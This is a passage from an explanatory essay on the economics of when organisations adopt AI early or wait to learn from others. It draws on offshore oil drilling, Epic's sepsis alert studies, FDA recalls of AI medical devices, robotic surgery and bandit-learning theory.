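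The experiment is a better guide to a consortium whose members run a trial together and share its benefits than to two hospitals that happen to buy the same alert. Those hospitals are not a team in this sense, because neither shares in the benefits of the other's success. Brütt also cites an experiment by Kwon (2020) in which groups kept experimenting after the odds of success had fallen below the point where theory predicts they would stop, so not all laboratory results on groups show too little experimentation.

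### Drilling before the lease runs out

Oil companies face a waiting game with much higher stakes. An exploratory well costs millions of dollars and may find nothing. Because oil deposits often extend or recur across adjacent areas, neighbouring firms can also learn about their own prospects from the result.

Hendricks and Porter (1996), in *The Timing and Incidence of Exploratory Drilling on Offshore Wildcat Tracts*, studied 2,255 leases that the US government sold off the coasts of Texas and Louisiana between 1954 and 1979. If an owner didn't begin exploring within five years, the tract went back to the government. The share of undrilled tracts that firms began to drill each quarter fell until the end of the third year, rose slowly, and then jumped to its peak in the last quarter of the lease. In areas where the government had sold more than 20 leases in the same year, firms drilled 32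 percent of the unexplored tracts in the first year, 15 percent in the third and 30 percent in the fifth. Firms never explored 24.3 percent of all the leases.

A waiting game would produce this pattern. In Hendricks and Porter's model of two neighbouring firms, each prefers to see the other's result before it drills, so in any quarter before the last, each drills with a probability of only about 5 percent at typical costs and revenues. In the last quarter neither gains by waiting, so both drill if their tracts still look worthwhile. The chance that neither drills before then is about 15 percent. Real oil prices hardly moved for most of the period, which makes it less likely that firms were waiting for a higher price. Differences between good and poor tracts can explain why drilling slowed after the first year, but not why it sped up at the end.

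Other evidence fits less well with the idea that firms were waiting to learn from their neighbours. If they were, nearby discoveries should have prompted them to drill, but Hendricks and Porter found that the number of wells drilled nearby predicted drilling better than the number of successful ones. They suggest that firms may have heard about discoveries late and relied on seeing where their rivals were drilling. A study from Alberta, *Information spillovers in onshore oil and gas exploration*, however, found that other firms' results influenced how much a firm explored.

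Small groups may have avoided the problem. Where the government had sold ten or fewer leases in an area in one year, drilling ended before the final year in about 65 percent of cases, which suggests that owners sometimes coordinated. Owners in areas with more leases seem not to have coordinated, although everyone could have gained. One likely obstacle was that a firm planning with its rivals would have revealed how it interpreted its seismic surveys and lost an advantage in the next auction.

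### What secrecy does to exploration

In *Information Externalities, Free Riding, and Optimal Exploration in the UK Oil Industry*, Hodgson (2024) estimated the cost of waiting in the northern North Sea between 1964 and 1990. British rules let a firm keep the results of an exploration well confidential for about five years before they became public, but information leaked sooner through shared contractors, data trades and visible activity at the well. To measure the leakage, Hodgson compared how strongly firms reacted to their own wells and to their rivals'. Firms behaved as if they had a 64 percent chance of seeing a rival's result before publication.

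Hodgson then simulated how the industry would have developed under other conditions. The table gives the surplus (firm and government revenue minus exploration and production costs) in billions of 2015 dollars.

| Simulation | Surplus | Surplus discounted to 1964 |
|---|---|---|
| Estimated behaviour and actual rules | 42.4 | 5.35 |
| No incentive to free-ride | 64.5 | 9.27 |
| All results shared at once, drilling decisions follow the same rules | 52.3 | 6.96 |
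| No results shared, drilling decisions follow the same rules | 30.2 | 3.23 |

Hodgson removed the incentive to free-ride by having each firm believe that no rival would drill again and that no hidden result would come out. Exploration then happened about 1.5 years earlier, and the surplus rose by 52 percent. Perfect information flow raised the surplus by about 24 percent, because firms drilled fewer wells in places that others already knew to be poor. No government could achieve either result directly, because the first depends on firms holding false beliefs and the second depends on firms not waiting more when they can expect to see every result.

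When a government shortens the confidentiality period, firms learn faster and waste fewer wells, but they also have more reason to wait for someone else's results. Cutting the period from five years to zero reduced the number of exploration wells by about 2.5 percent, while the number of blocks developed per well rose by 11.6 percent. A longer period discourages waiting, since the results come too late to be worth much, but firms then repeat each other's failures.

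Hodgson tried periods of 0, 2.5, 5, 7.5 and 10 years, letting firms adjust their behaviour each time. Immediate publication had the highest estimated discounted surplus, at $6.85 billion. That was 28 percent more than under the actual five-year rule, which was a compromise between the government and the oil companies. A period of 7.5 years also did better than five or ten. Lengthening the period beyond five years at first reduced free-riding by enough to outweigh the extra wasted drilling. Further increases had a diminishing effect on waiting, partly because so much information leaked whatever the rule, and by ten years the extra waste outweighed the reduction in free-riding.

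The 28 percent figure should be treated with some caution. In another of Hodgson's simulations, firms share all results and adjust their drilling accordingly, which appears to be the same policy as immediate publication, yet the discounted surplus is only $4.72 billion, less than under the actual rule. The finding that publication has opposing effects is safer to rely on than the exact size of the gain.

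### Farmers and their neighbours

Studies of farming cover many small decision-makers who know each other. *Learning by Doing and Learning from Others* (Foster and Rosenzweig, 1995) followed rural Indian households as high-yielding seeds spread during the Green Revolution. Farmers earned more from the new seeds when they or their neighbours had more experience with them. But when deciding whether to plant them, farmers did not fully take into account what the rest of the village would learn from their experience.

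Bandiera and Rasul (2006), in *Social Networks and Technology Adoption in Northern Mozambique*, asked whether farmers' decisions to grow sunflowers depended on how many of their family and friends already did. Farmers who knew a few adopters were more likely to adopt the crop than those who knew none or many. This would make sense if a few adopters provide useful information, while many make it worthwhile to wait for more. Farmers who were better informed about the crop responded less to what others did. The pattern fits strategic delay, though it can't show that any particular farmer was waiting on purpose.

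### From oil wells to AI

None of these studies observed organisations deploying AI. The result most likely to carry over is the Sydney finding that people experiment less when they can also learn about their own choice from others' results. Organisations that can use their own results in several places may be an exception. In Hodgson's data, oil firms explored more where they held a larger share of the surrounding blocks, because they could use the results themselves. A hospital group with forty sites has a similar reason to try a tool at one of them.

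The estimates of lost surplus do not apply to hospitals, where some of the delay that counts as waste in the North Sea would be sensible caution. An unsuccessful well mainly costs its owner money and harms few bystanders, so Hodgson could treat drilling 1.5 years earlier as a gain. A poor sepsis alert can harm patients, and if many hospitals adopt it early, more patients are exposed before anyone finds the fault.

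Evidence about an AI model also goes out of date faster than evidence about geology. A well drilled in 1975 was still informative about the same rock in 1985, whereas Epic replaced its sepsis model after about four years. Under a five-year confidentiality rule, the first results would have come out after the new version. Prompt publication is therefore more valuable for AI than for oil, although disclosure rules for AI incidents could still give organisations more reason to wait. Hospitals also have a motive to wait that oil firms lack, because a later version of an alert may be better, whereas the amount of oil under a block won't increase.

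Oil firms could also judge more easily whether a result applied to them. Hodgson estimated a correlation of 0.47 between the chances of success on adjacent blocks, falling to almost zero three blocks away. Hospitals differ in ways that their locations don't reveal. Michigan and Emory, for example, would have needed very different alert thresholds for the same model. But hospitals in different cities seldom compete for patients, so they should have less to lose by sharing results than oil firms did. Banks that use AI to compete for the same customers are more like the oil firms in this respect.

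The Gulf leases had an expiry date, and many owners drilled only when it was close. A hospital waiting for others to try an AI tool usually has no such deadline to end its wait.

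## Why some firms go first anyway, sometimes too early

Even without a deadline, a firm will start if it expects to gain more than it loses by going early. In the two-hospital example, each hospital waited because using an untested tool would mean an average loss of 2.5 in the first year. A hospital would go ahead if early use also brought it new customers, data or prestige worth more than 2.5. It would also go ahead if other people bore most of the harm from a bad tool, and in that case it may start too early.

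### What a first mover hopes to keep

Business research on going first mostly concerns firms that sell new products. Lieberman and Montgomery (1988) reviewed this research in *First-Mover Advantages* and identified three main advantages. A pioneer can stay ahead in technology by learning from its own production or winning patents. It can also secure scarce resources before rivals do, and its customers may face switching costs. Later entrants, however, can free-ride on the pioneer's investments, wait until the technology and the market are less uncertain, and enter with a newer technology while the pioneer is slow to change.

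An organisation that uses AI but doesn't develop it can hope for similar rewards. A bank that deploys a customer-service assistant early might win customers from slower banks, collect conversations that help to improve the assistant, and give its staff a head start. Its needs may also shape the vendor's next version and the standards that later users have to follow. Some of these rewards don't last, because the vendor can sell the improved version to every other bank and trained staff can leave. The bank will probably keep the benefit of knowing how to run the system longest, since settings and routines that suit one organisation often don't suit another.

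According to Kellogg Insight, pioneers do better where buyers judge quality subjectively, as with champagne, and later entrants have a better chance where buyers can measure quality. Hospitals can check a sepsis alert against patient records, so being known as the first to use or sell it should matter little.

### Whether the lead lasts

Early studies suggested that pioneers kept a large advantage. In one widely used business database, they had an average market share of about 29 percent. But the database left out firms that had failed, and 52 percent of the firms in it called themselves pioneers. Golder and Tellis (1993), in *Pioneer Advantage*, searched old periodicals and books for the first firm to sell in each of 50 product categories. In the 36 categories where they could identify the pioneer, 47 percent of pioneers had failed and only 11 percent still led the market. The average pioneer's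 share was 10 percent, or 19 percent without the failures. In categories that began after the Second World War, the typical pioneer led for five years.

Golder and Tellis contrasted these pioneers with "early leaders", the firms that had the largest share when a market began to grow. Early leaders entered 13 years after the pioneer on average. Only 8 percent had failed, and 53 percent still led. This comparison is biased toward followers, because early leaders have by definition already succeeded, and it leaves out followers that entered and failed. The study therefore shows that going first doesn't secure a market, but not that waiting is safer. It also measured market share, not profit. Golder and Tellis note that a pioneer might make good money before it disappears, and that a small chance of dominating a market may justify the risk.

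UCLA Anderson Review's *How First-Mover Advantage, Once Unquestioned, Lost Its Grip on Entrepreneurs* describes several later studies of pioneers' profits and the conditions under which pioneers do well. Boulding and Christen found in 2003 that going first lowered long-term profits on average. Suarez and Lanzolla found that pioneers were more likely to succeed where markets and technology changed slowly. In a 2016 study of European mobile networks, the pioneers of the second generation lost their advantages in both market share and profit when the third generation arrived.

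*First In, First Out?* (Srinivasan, Lilien and Rangaswamy, 2004) studied 45 office products and consumer durables and found that network effects, where a product becomes more useful as more people use it, shortened pioneers' survival on average, though one might expect them to create a lasting lead. The exceptions were more radical and technologically intense products.

AI changes quickly, so an early deployer's lead is likely to be short unless it keeps replacing what it has deployed. UCLA Anderson Review reports that Lieberman now thinks industry giants should usually be fast followers, while a small start-up's only good option is to pioneer a market or a niche within one. So some firms go first because they would have little to sell if they waited.

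### When other people bear the harm

So far, each hospital in the example has borne the whole loss of 15 from a bad tool. Suppose instead that outsiders, such as patients who receive no compensation, bear 10 of it. The hospital's expected payoff in period 1 is then 0.5 × 10 − 0.5 × 5 = +2.5. It no longer has a reason to wait, so both hospitals deploy immediately. The table compares the two cases, using the symmetric equilibrium of the waiting game.

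| | Hospitals bear all 15 | Outsiders bear 10 of the 15 |
|---|---|---|
| Hospital's own payoff in period 1 if it deploys | −2.5 | +2.5 |
| Chance that each hospital deploys in period 1 | 4/9 | 1 |
| Each hospital's payoff over both periods | 2.0 | 7.0 |
| Expected harm to outsiders | 0 | 10 |
| Total for everyone | 4.0 | 4.0 |
| Best possible total | 6.5 | 6.5 |

When both hospitals rush, they gain 14 between them and outsiders lose 10. The total of 4.0 is 2.5 below the best total, because the second deployment exposes more people to a possibly bad tool without anyone learning anything new.

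The totals in the two columns match because each hospital adds 2.0 to both. In the waiting game, each hospital ends up with exactly what a deployment is worth, 2.0. When everybody rushes, each deployment is still worth 2.0 after counting the harm to outsiders. Rushing and waiting therefore waste the same amount in this example, however many hospitals there are, but outsiders bear the loss from rushing.

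Whether firms deploy early too rarely or too often depends on how the loss is divided between them and outsiders. Let p be the chance that the tool is good, G the gain from a good tool, L the total loss from a bad one, and h the part of L that outsiders bear.

- **Too little:** pG is less than (1 − p)(L − h), although a single trial would benefit the group as a whole. The decider expects to lose by going first, so each waits for another and there may be no trial.
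- **Too much:** pG is more than (1 − p)(L − h) but less than (1 − p)L. The decider expects to gain in the first year while society expects to lose, so everyone starts at once when one trial would have been enough.

In the example, the switch comes when outsiders bear more than 5 of the 15. Below that point, harm to outsiders partly offsets the incentive to wait. If they bear 2.5, each hospital deploys with probability 0.72 and the total rises to 4.7, the most that two hospitals following the same rule can achieve. This is an unfair way to get a trial started, because the outsiders have not agreed to bear the harm that offsets the hospitals' reluctance.

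Shifting harm to outsiders can also lead hospitals to run trials that shouldn't happen. If the chance that the tool is good is only 0.30, even two hospitals that share the result can expect to lose 2.1 between them by running a trial, but a lone hospital that bears only 5 of the loss can expect to gain 2.2. Making hospitals pay for all the harm would prevent such trials, but it would also bring back the waiting game when the probability is 0.5.

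The chance to take customers from a rival distorts the decision in a similar way, because a bank counts the customers it wins as a gain even though another bank loses them. Competing banks are therefore more likely to rush than hospitals in different cities.

Some economic theory favours a slow start even without rivalry. Yu, Fleming and colleagues (2026), in *AI Adoption in S&P 500 Firms*, summarise models by Acemoglu and Lensman in which a new technology may turn out to be disastrous. In these models, gradual adoption is best because society learns about the danger before every sector depends on the technology. Adoption should be slower still if the technology is growing faster and the possible damage is large.

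### Early AI adopters and their results

Most US businesses do not yet report using AI. In the Census Bureau's regular survey, the share that had used it in the previous two weeks rose from 17.3 percent in November 2025 to 24.6 percent in the period ending October 4, 2026, according to Kent Applied's *Healthcare's AI use, every two weeks*. In *The U.S. Census Bureau and "Super Intelligence"*, Willison (2026) calculated a recent average of 40.7 percent for firms with at least 250 employees. Thorough use is rarer. Yu and colleagues had a language model score the annual reports of S&P 500 companies and judged that 11 percent had deeply embedded AI in their business in 2025.

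The most direct evidence on timing comes from China. In *"First-mover" or "Fast-follower"?*, published in *Foreign Economics & Management*, He and Li (2026) analysed listed firms from 2000 to 2023. They found that competitive advantage rose with the pace of AI adoption up to a point and then fell. They measured advantage by return on investment and by how far a firm's prices exceeded its costs, relative to its industry. Pace mattered less for firms with more digital assets and more executives who knew information technology. Most of the period came before generative AI, and a firm that adopts quickly isn't necessarily the first to do so.

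US factories that adopt AI can lose productivity in the early years. In *The Rise of Industrial AI in America*, McElheran, Yang and colleagues (2025) used Census surveys of manufacturers for 2017 and 2021. In an ordinary regression on the 2021 data, plants with AI use one standard deviation higher were 1.33 percent less productive than otherwise similar plants. A second method, which gave a loss of about 44 percent, compared AI use between plants that did and did not report a lack of AI expertise as a barrier. That estimate therefore applies to plants whose decision to use AI depended on having the expertise. This difference shifted AI use by only about 8 percent, so even a small direct link between expertise and productivity would greatly distort the result, which makes the direction of the effect more believable than its size.

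Early adopters that survived grew faster later. Among younger plants, labour productivity grew about 2 percent more between 2017 and 2021 for each standard deviation increase in AI use. Older plants lost more at first, and about half of their loss came from abandoning management practices that had worked. Economists call this pattern of early losses and later gains a J-curve. Yu and colleagues also found a J-curve in profit margins, but no difference in revenue per employee. They make no claim about cause.

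*Estimating the innovation benefits of first-mover and second-mover strategies* (Nafizah, Roper and Mole, 2023) found evidence in favour of second movers among very small British firms. It compared firms that adopted AI before 2012 with firms that adopted it between 2012 and 2015. The later adopters were 17 percent more likely than non-adopters to introduce new products between 2015 and 2018. But they made up only 0.68 percent of the sample, or roughly 40 firms, and the earlier adopters may have introduced their new products before 2015. Later adopters of machine learning, a separate category in the survey, were less likely to introduce new products.

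One problem with all these comparisons is that adopters differed from other firms before they adopted AI. *Firm Data on AI* (Yotzov, Barrero and colleagues, 2026), a survey of nearly 6,000 executives in four countries, found more AI use at younger and more productive firms. Nine in ten of the executives reported no effect of AI on employment or productivity over the previous three years, so AI is unlikely to have made those firms more productive. *The Adoption of Industrial AI in America* (McElheran, Yang and colleagues, 2026) found that size and structured management of production predict adoption among US factories.

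In the factory data, this selection accounts for the whole apparent benefit of AI. Before any adjustment for size, plants with more AI produced more value. The advantage became statistically insignificant when McElheran and colleagues adjusted for size and industry, and it became the 1.33 percent shortfall when they also adjusted for management, age and capital. Selection may account for some of the shortfall too, since plants that were less productive in 2019 were, if anything, slightly more likely to use AI. The later growth figures also leave out plants that closed. BCG's comparison of thorough AI users with beginners could have the same weakness.

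None of these studies separates firms that waited on purpose from firms that were merely late.

### Two reversals and a late start

In June 2024, the trade magazine Restaurant Business reported that McDonald's was ending its test, at more than 100 restaurants, of a system built with IBM that took drive-through orders by voice. Its rivals continued with voice ordering, since they used different suppliers and could reasonably hope to do better, and McDonald's had said little in public about what went wrong. Within weeks, Taco Bell's owner said it would extend voice ordering to hundreds of drive-throughs, and in early 2025 Wendy's announced plans to put its own system in at least 500 restaurants. In August 2025, Taco Bell's technology chief told the Wall Street Journal that the chain was reconsidering where to use its system, after customers had complained about errors and played pranks on it.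 Taco Bell had by then installed it in more than 500 restaurants, so it seems to have learned the system's limits largely from its own experience.

Klarna, a Swedish payments company, announced in February 2024 that its AI assistant was doing the work of 700 customer-service agents. In May 2025, its chief executive told Bloomberg that too much attention to cost had lowered quality, and Klarna began recruiting people again, though it kept the assistant. Two months later, Commonwealth Bank of Australia said it would cut 45 customer-service jobs after introducing a voice bot. It withdrew the cuts in August, after the finance workers' union said call volumes were rising. The bank made a similar mistake to Klarna's even though Klarna's had been well publicised. Other firms may have learned from Klarna, but companies that quietly drop a plan seldom make the news.

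Google was cautious about releasing conversational AI. It presented a chatbot model called LaMDA in 2021 but did not open it to the general public. OpenAI released ChatGPT on November 30, 2022. Two weeks later, CNBC reported that Google's leaders had told staff that wrong answers would damage Google's reputation more than a start-up's. In February 2023, Google announced its own chatbot, Bard, and an advertisement for it contained a factual error about a space telescope. Google's parent company, Alphabet, lost about $100 billion in market value the day the error was reported.

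Google was not a deliberate second mover at first, because it had not waited in order to learn from OpenAI. Google still learned from ChatGPT that people would use a chatbot that made mistakes. By February it was still concerned about errors, but a competitor now had the users. Despite the delay, Google later became one of the leading suppliers of such models.

### Release as a way to learn

OpenAI has defended early release as a way to make AI safer. In 2019, it published its language model GPT-2 in stages, starting with the smallest version, so it could watch for misuse before releasing the rest. In *Planning for AGI and beyond* (2023), its chief executive, Sam Altman, argued that releasing gradually more powerful systems, instead of working in secret until a system is very powerful, gives the public and governments time to adapt and lets developers correct mistakes while the stakes are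 lower.

The argument for wide release is strongest for failures that testers would not think to look for. Millions of users try things that a few hundred testers don't, and some faults are so rare that only wide use reveals them. For common faults, a firm would learn nearly as much from a small release and expose far fewer people. The case for releasing a system to everyone at once therefore depends on how rare the important failures are.

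It also depends on whether experience with one model applies to the next. A year without serious accidents is reassuring about the model people used that year, but less so about a successor with new abilities. Releases also affect competitors. Google's hurried announcement suggests that one company's gradual schedule can lead another to speed up its own. OpenAI gains customers and revenue from releasing early, so it would have a reason to do so even if the public learned little, though that doesn't make its argument wrong.

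### Learning from mistakes and copying products

Second movers can learn how a system fails, or they can copy the system itself. Learning from a hospital's false alarms does not harm that hospital, but a company that copies a product can sell it in competition with the original. Copying is usually cheaper than inventing but still costly. Kellogg Insight cites a study of industries such as chemicals and electronics in which imitation cost about two-thirds as much as development.

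In September 2026, three US security agencies accused six Chinese companies, including DeepSeek and Alibaba, of distilling American AI models on an industrial scale, according to The Next Web's *US intelligence advisory names six Chinese AI firms*. Distillation means training a model on the outputs of a stronger one, so that it gains some of the stronger model's abilities without the same research. Chinese officials defended the method as a standard technique, Reuters reported in *China taps US AI models to train home-grown rivals*. Distillation isn't in itself illegal, but OpenAI and Anthropic forbid customers to use their models' outputs to build competing ones.

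American developers can complain that distillation costs them sales and reduces the reward for going first. Restrictions on distillation would protect a developer's investment without making it harder to learn from a deployer's mistakes, as long as users were still free to test models and publish the faults they find.

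## How lessons reach later hospitals, and what is lost on the way

A hospital that waits for others to try an AI tool still has to find out how it went. It may read a published study, receive a corrected version from the vendor, see a recall notice, hear from other hospitals or hire someone who has used the tool elsewhere. Some of this information arrives too late to affect the hospital's decision, and some doesn't apply to that hospital.

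### The Epic sepsis study

Epic built and tested its first sepsis model on records of 405,000 patient encounters, according to Healthcare IT News' *Research suggests Epic Sepsis Model is lacking in predictive power*. In its own documents, Epic reported an accuracy between 0.76 and 0.83, on a scale where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. Andrew Wong and colleagues at the University of Michigan then checked the model against hospital stays there between December 2018 and October 2019. They reported an accuracy of 0.63 in a study published in June 2021.

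MedCity News (2021) reported that the alert went off for nearly a fifth of all hospitalised patients. Yet it caught sepsis that clinicians had missed in only 7 percent of all patients with sepsis.

The two accuracy figures differed partly because Epic and Michigan defined sepsis differently. Epic relied on billing codes. Karandeep Singh, who led the Michigan study, said in the university's *Popular sepsis prediction tool less accurate than claimed* that Epic's analysis wasn't wrong, but that its definition was imprecise and not the one that matters to patients. Billing codes are also a poor guide to when sepsis began, which matters because an early warning is useful only if it comes before doctors have noticed the problem. A hospital that saw only Epic's figure could not easily have known about these limitations.

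A hospital that saw only Michigan's figure could also have misjudged the model. *Patient Versus Prediction-Level Evaluation of a Dynamic Clinical Prediction Model of Sepsis* reports that accuracy in outside tests of the first version ranged from 0.47, slightly worse than guessing, to 0.83. At some hospitals, the model did about as well as Epic had promised.

The Michigan study appeared about three years after Epic released the model and 20 months after the study's last patient was admitted. The second version had been out for more than three years when Wong and colleagues published the first outside study of it to cover several health systems. By August 2025, 95 organisations with 731 hospitals were already using that version.

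In that later study, the second version of the product, unlike the first, kept a fair level of accuracy when the researchers counted only warnings that came before doctors had ordered antibiotics or tests for infection. In the cases it caught, its warnings typically came 1.4 to 7.1 hours ahead of the doctors, depending on the health system. The study did not examine whether fewer patients died.

### What a follower gains by watching

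Jung, Kannan and Lutz (2020), in *Quantifying the Burden of Exploration and the Unfairness of Free Riding*, calculated how much a learner can save by watching another. They used a version of the bandit problem with several options, such as competing alerts, each of which gives results that vary around an unknown average. If the best option has the average μ*, a learner's regret after t choices is

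R(t) = t × μ* − the expected total reward from its t choices.

Regret is what the learner expects to lose by not knowing the best option from the start. For a learner on its own, regret must grow at least in proportion to log t, where t is the number of choices made. Early bad luck can make a good option look bad, so the learner has to keep retrying options that seem poor. If regret is exactly proportional to log t, a hospital loses as much between its 100th and 10,000th choices as in its first 100.

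A follower that can watch such a learner does much better. Its regret stays below a fixed limit, written O(1), however long it goes on. The follower divides time into periods, each twice as long as the one before. At the start of each period, it finds the option that has given the other learner the best average result and uses it until the period ends. If the other learner has tried some option too few times, the follower first makes up the missing trials itself.

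A mistake causes a larger loss in later periods because they are longer, but it also becomes less likely as the other learner's evidence grows. The expected loss in period j is at most roughly proportional to 2^j × e^(−aj), where a is larger when the other learner makes more trials and when the best option is further ahead of the rest. If a is greater than ln 2, or about 0.69, the chance of a mistake falls faster than the loss from it rises, so the expected losses shrink from one period to the next and add up to a finite total.

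In this simple case, the follower doesn't need to see the other learner's results. It can copy whichever option the other has chosen most often, as long as the other learner is very unlikely to spend much of its time on poor options. Jung and colleagues describe a learner that occasionally spends a long period on the option that looks worst. Its own regret still grows only in proportion to log t, but a follower that copies its most frequent choice no longer has bounded regret.

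### When hospitals differ

The result is weaker when the same option suits some users better than others. Jung and colleagues describe each user by a list of numbers. For a hospital, these might include its patients' ages and the share who arrive through the emergency department. Each option has a matching list of numbers for how well it works with each characteristic. A user's average reward from that option is found by multiplying the two lists item by item and adding up the products.

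A follower, user 1, can still keep its regret bounded if its own list is a combination of the others' lists,

x_1 = c_2 x_2 + c_3 x_3 + … ,

and if the weights c are small. The number of trials that the proof requires from each of the other users is proportional to the sum of the squared weights.

Suppose hospitals differ only in their share of patients over 65, and the first two deployers have shares of 40 and 60 percent. A follower with 50 percent is an equal mix of the two, so its weights are 0.5 and 0.5, and their squares add up to 0.5. A follower with 80 percent lies outside the range, so it must double the second hospital's result and subtract the first's. Its weights are 2 and −1, and their squares add up to 5. It needs ten times as many trials from each hospital as the 50 percent follower does, because doubling a result also doubles any error in it. The theorem gives no guarantee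 for a children's hospital, because it is not a combination of adult hospitals.

The follower must also know both the other users' characteristics and their results. If either is missing, its regret can again grow with log t, as if it were learning alone. Suppose a tool helps one type of patient and harms another. A follower that hears of another hospital's success but doesn't know which type of patient that hospital treats can't tell whether the tool will help or harm its own patients. If it knows the type of patient but not the result, it may be no better off.

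Good journal articles supply much of what the theorem requires. Wong and colleagues describe the patients at each of their four health systems and find that the second version worked better where more cases of sepsis began before admission. At Emory, 72 percent of cases began in the emergency department and the model scored 0.90. At Michigan, the figures were 39 percent and 0.82. Another hospital can look up its own share of such cases and get a rough idea of how well the model would work there.

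Later hospitals usually learn much less from the trade press. Bruce's report that Epic's software had made some hospitals' AI tools redundant is a useful warning for other Epic customers, but not for hospitals with a different records supplier. Technology chiefs also told Bruce which uses of AI they still refuse. They may have good reasons, but a hospital that has never used a tool has no results to share.

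The theorem also assumes that the first user never waits for anyone else, that its results are visible immediately, and that the options stay the same. The last assumption is a particular problem for AI.

### Updates that make lessons expire

The first version of Epic's sepsis model used one fixed set of weights for warning signs at every hospital. *Performance of a Sepsis Prediction Model Across Different Sepsis Definitions* explains that the second version is a different kind of model, which Epic trains on each hospital's own records. The second version came out 17 months after the Michigan study. The study's main finding was then out of date for hospitals choosing a product, but it still applied to the many organisations that kept the first version. In the theorem's terms, each new version is an option that nobody has tried.

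Local training also makes results harder to pass on, since two hospitals with version 2 run different models under the same name. Wong and colleagues tested only locally trained copies, so a small hospital without enough records or staff to do this training can't assume that their figures apply.

Some lessons still apply after a model is updated. Every sepsis prediction model, for instance, is known to raise too many false alarms, so a later hospital can plan for them whichever version it buys.

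A vendor's fix can arrive years late, as Epic's did, and the hospital still won't know whether the new version will work there. Generative AI may make this worse, because a supplier can replace the model behind a writing assistant without the hospital installing anything.

A hospital can test a new version by running it silently, with its scores hidden from staff. The four health systems in the 2026 study could not do this for both versions because they already depended on the alerts for patient care. This may have made the second version look better than it was, since an alert can prompt a doctor to order cultures and antibiotics, and the researchers used those orders to decide who had sepsis. A second mover can avoid this problem by testing silently before it turns on its first alert.

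### How soon recalls reveal faults

Recall notices are more direct. When a manufacturer corrects or withdraws a medical device because of a fault, the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) publishes the recall and its cause. In *Early Recalls and Clinical Validation Gaps in Artificial Intelligence–Enabled Medical Devices* (2025), Lee, Kramer and colleagues matched 950 AI devices to these records in November 2024. They found 182 recalls involving 60 of the devices, and diagnostic or measurement errors accounted for 109 of the recalls.

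Of the 182 recalls, 79 (43.4 percent) came within a year of the FDA clearing the device. This was about double the rate for all devices cleared by the same route, which doesn't require manufacturers to run new tests on people. But one device can have several recalls, so a hospital deciding how long to wait needs to know what share of devices were recalled. The table shows this share, calculated from the study's estimates of how many devices had not been recalled after one, three and five years.

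| Time since clearance | Devices with a first recall | Average per year |
|---|---|---|
| First year | 3.4% | 3.4% |
| Second and third years | 3.1% | 1.6% |
| Fourth and fifth years | 1.7% | 0.9% |

A hospital that waits a year therefore avoids the period of highest risk, and each further year of waiting brings less benefit. But about 97 in 100 devices are not recalled in their first year, and waiting to adopt one of those may deny patients a useful tool. Waiting a year makes more sense for a device that could do serious harm than for one that schedules scans.

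Waiting a year after a device is authorised isn't long enough to see most recalls. Ren, Zheng and colleagues (2026), in *Clinical Evidence and FDA Recalls of Artificial Intelligence–Enabled Medical Devices*, studied 903 devices, of which manufacturers had recalled 43. Half of those recalls came more than 458 days after authorisation, and a quarter took about three years or more.

These figures also depend on somebody using the devices. Ren and colleagues found that the most common problems among recalled devices concerned how people used them, and such problems can't appear until a device is in use. If every hospital waited a year after clearance, many of the first-year recalls would probably come in the second year instead. A follower should therefore ask how many hospitals have used a device and for how long, because the clearance date is only a rough substitute for that information.

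A hospital may learn more from checking whether the manufacturer has tested a device on patients' data than from the device's age, and it can do so on the first day. Lee and colleagues found that the odds of a recall were 2.8 times as high for devices with no reported clinical validation. In Ren and colleagues' data, manufacturers recalled 7.8 percent of devices without a clinical performance study and 2.6 percent of those with one. The difference became much less certain once they allowed for other features, such as whether the product combined software with hardware. Even a device with a clinical study may not have been shown to help patients. One 2026 article is titled *1,357 AI medical devices cleared, 3 actually tested on patient outcomes*.

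Recalls miss many problems. Lee and colleagues could not count faults that a manufacturer fixed in an ordinary software update without calling it a recall. A tool that works as designed but helps nobody may never be recalled. Recalls can also take years to resolve. Of the 182 in the study, 108 were still unresolved when it ended, 20 of them after more than three years.

### Skills that each hospital learns again

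Lessons about how to do something are the hardest to pass on. Robotic surgery is a useful comparison because the machine was much the same everywhere, but surgeons had to learn to use it. In the 2000s, US surgeons began to remove cancerous prostates through small cuts with the da Vinci robot. *Diffusion of Surgical Innovations, Patient Safety, and Minimally Invasive Radical Prostatectomy* (Parsons, Messer and colleagues, 2014) used national hospital records of about 400,000 prostate removals from 2003 to 2009 to compare the new method with open surgery on official safety indicators of avoidable harm, such as accidental cuts and bleeding.

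Over the whole period, the two methods were about equally safe after the researchers adjusted for the better health of the robotic-surgery patients. But in 2005, the year before the new method passed 10 percent of operations and began to spread quickly, patients who had it faced twice the odds of a safety problem.

Teaching hospitals took up the method first. It spread quickly there from 2006, and in 2005 the odds of a safety problem were 2.7 times those of open surgery. In other hospitals it spread quickly from 2008, and in 2007 the odds were 2.0 times those of open surgery. The later hospitals may therefore have had much the same bad year two years after the earlier ones. Parsons and colleagues suggest that a national monitoring system could have found the problems in teaching hospitals in time to spare patients elsewhere.

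The evidence for that second bad year is weak. The estimate of 2.0 has a margin of error from 0.8 to 5.2, so the later hospitals may have had no extra problems. The researchers also compared the methods separately in every year, which makes it more likely that one year would look bad by chance. But the pattern has a precedent. When surgeons began to remove gallbladders through small cuts around 1990, injuries to the bile duct rose sharply, then fell as surgeons gained experience.

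Hospitals that watched how quickly others were buying the robot also had bad information. The manufacturer's widely quoted estimates put the robot's share of prostate removals at 70 percent in 2007 and 85 percent in 2008. National records show 14 and 28 percent. A hospital that believed the manufacturer would have thought it was among the last to adopt, and that the method had a much longer track record than it did.

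Holding back doesn't seem to have harmed patients much. *Radical Prostatectomy Innovation and Outcomes at Military and Civilian Institutions* (2017) found that US military hospitals used the new method less than civilian ones did, and that their patients had comparable results. Surgeons now use robots for more than 85 percent of US prostate removals, according to *The Revolution in Surgery That Saves Millions of Lives*, so the slower hospitals were late to adopt a method that lasted.

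Hiring is one way to acquire such skills. Singh, for example, later left Michigan to become chief health AI officer at UC San Diego Health, bringing firsthand knowledge of how a sepsis alert can fail. But people also bring old habits. Newer robots allow surgeons to operate with the patient lying flat, which avoids injuries that can occur when the legs are raised and apart. In the survey *Trends in Positioning for Robotic Prostatectomy*, most surgeons still used the older position, although nearly two-thirds had access to the newer robot. The researchers attributed this partly to surgeons' training.

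Professional bodies can spread good practice more widely. In June 2026 the Joint Commission, which accredits US hospitals, launched a certification for the responsible use of AI, according to HIT Consultant (2026). Such a scheme can teach hospitals how to govern and check their tools, but they still need to know how a particular alert performed at a similar hospital. They depend on other hospitals to report those results, which those hospitals may have reasons to avoid doing.

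### Who follows by choice

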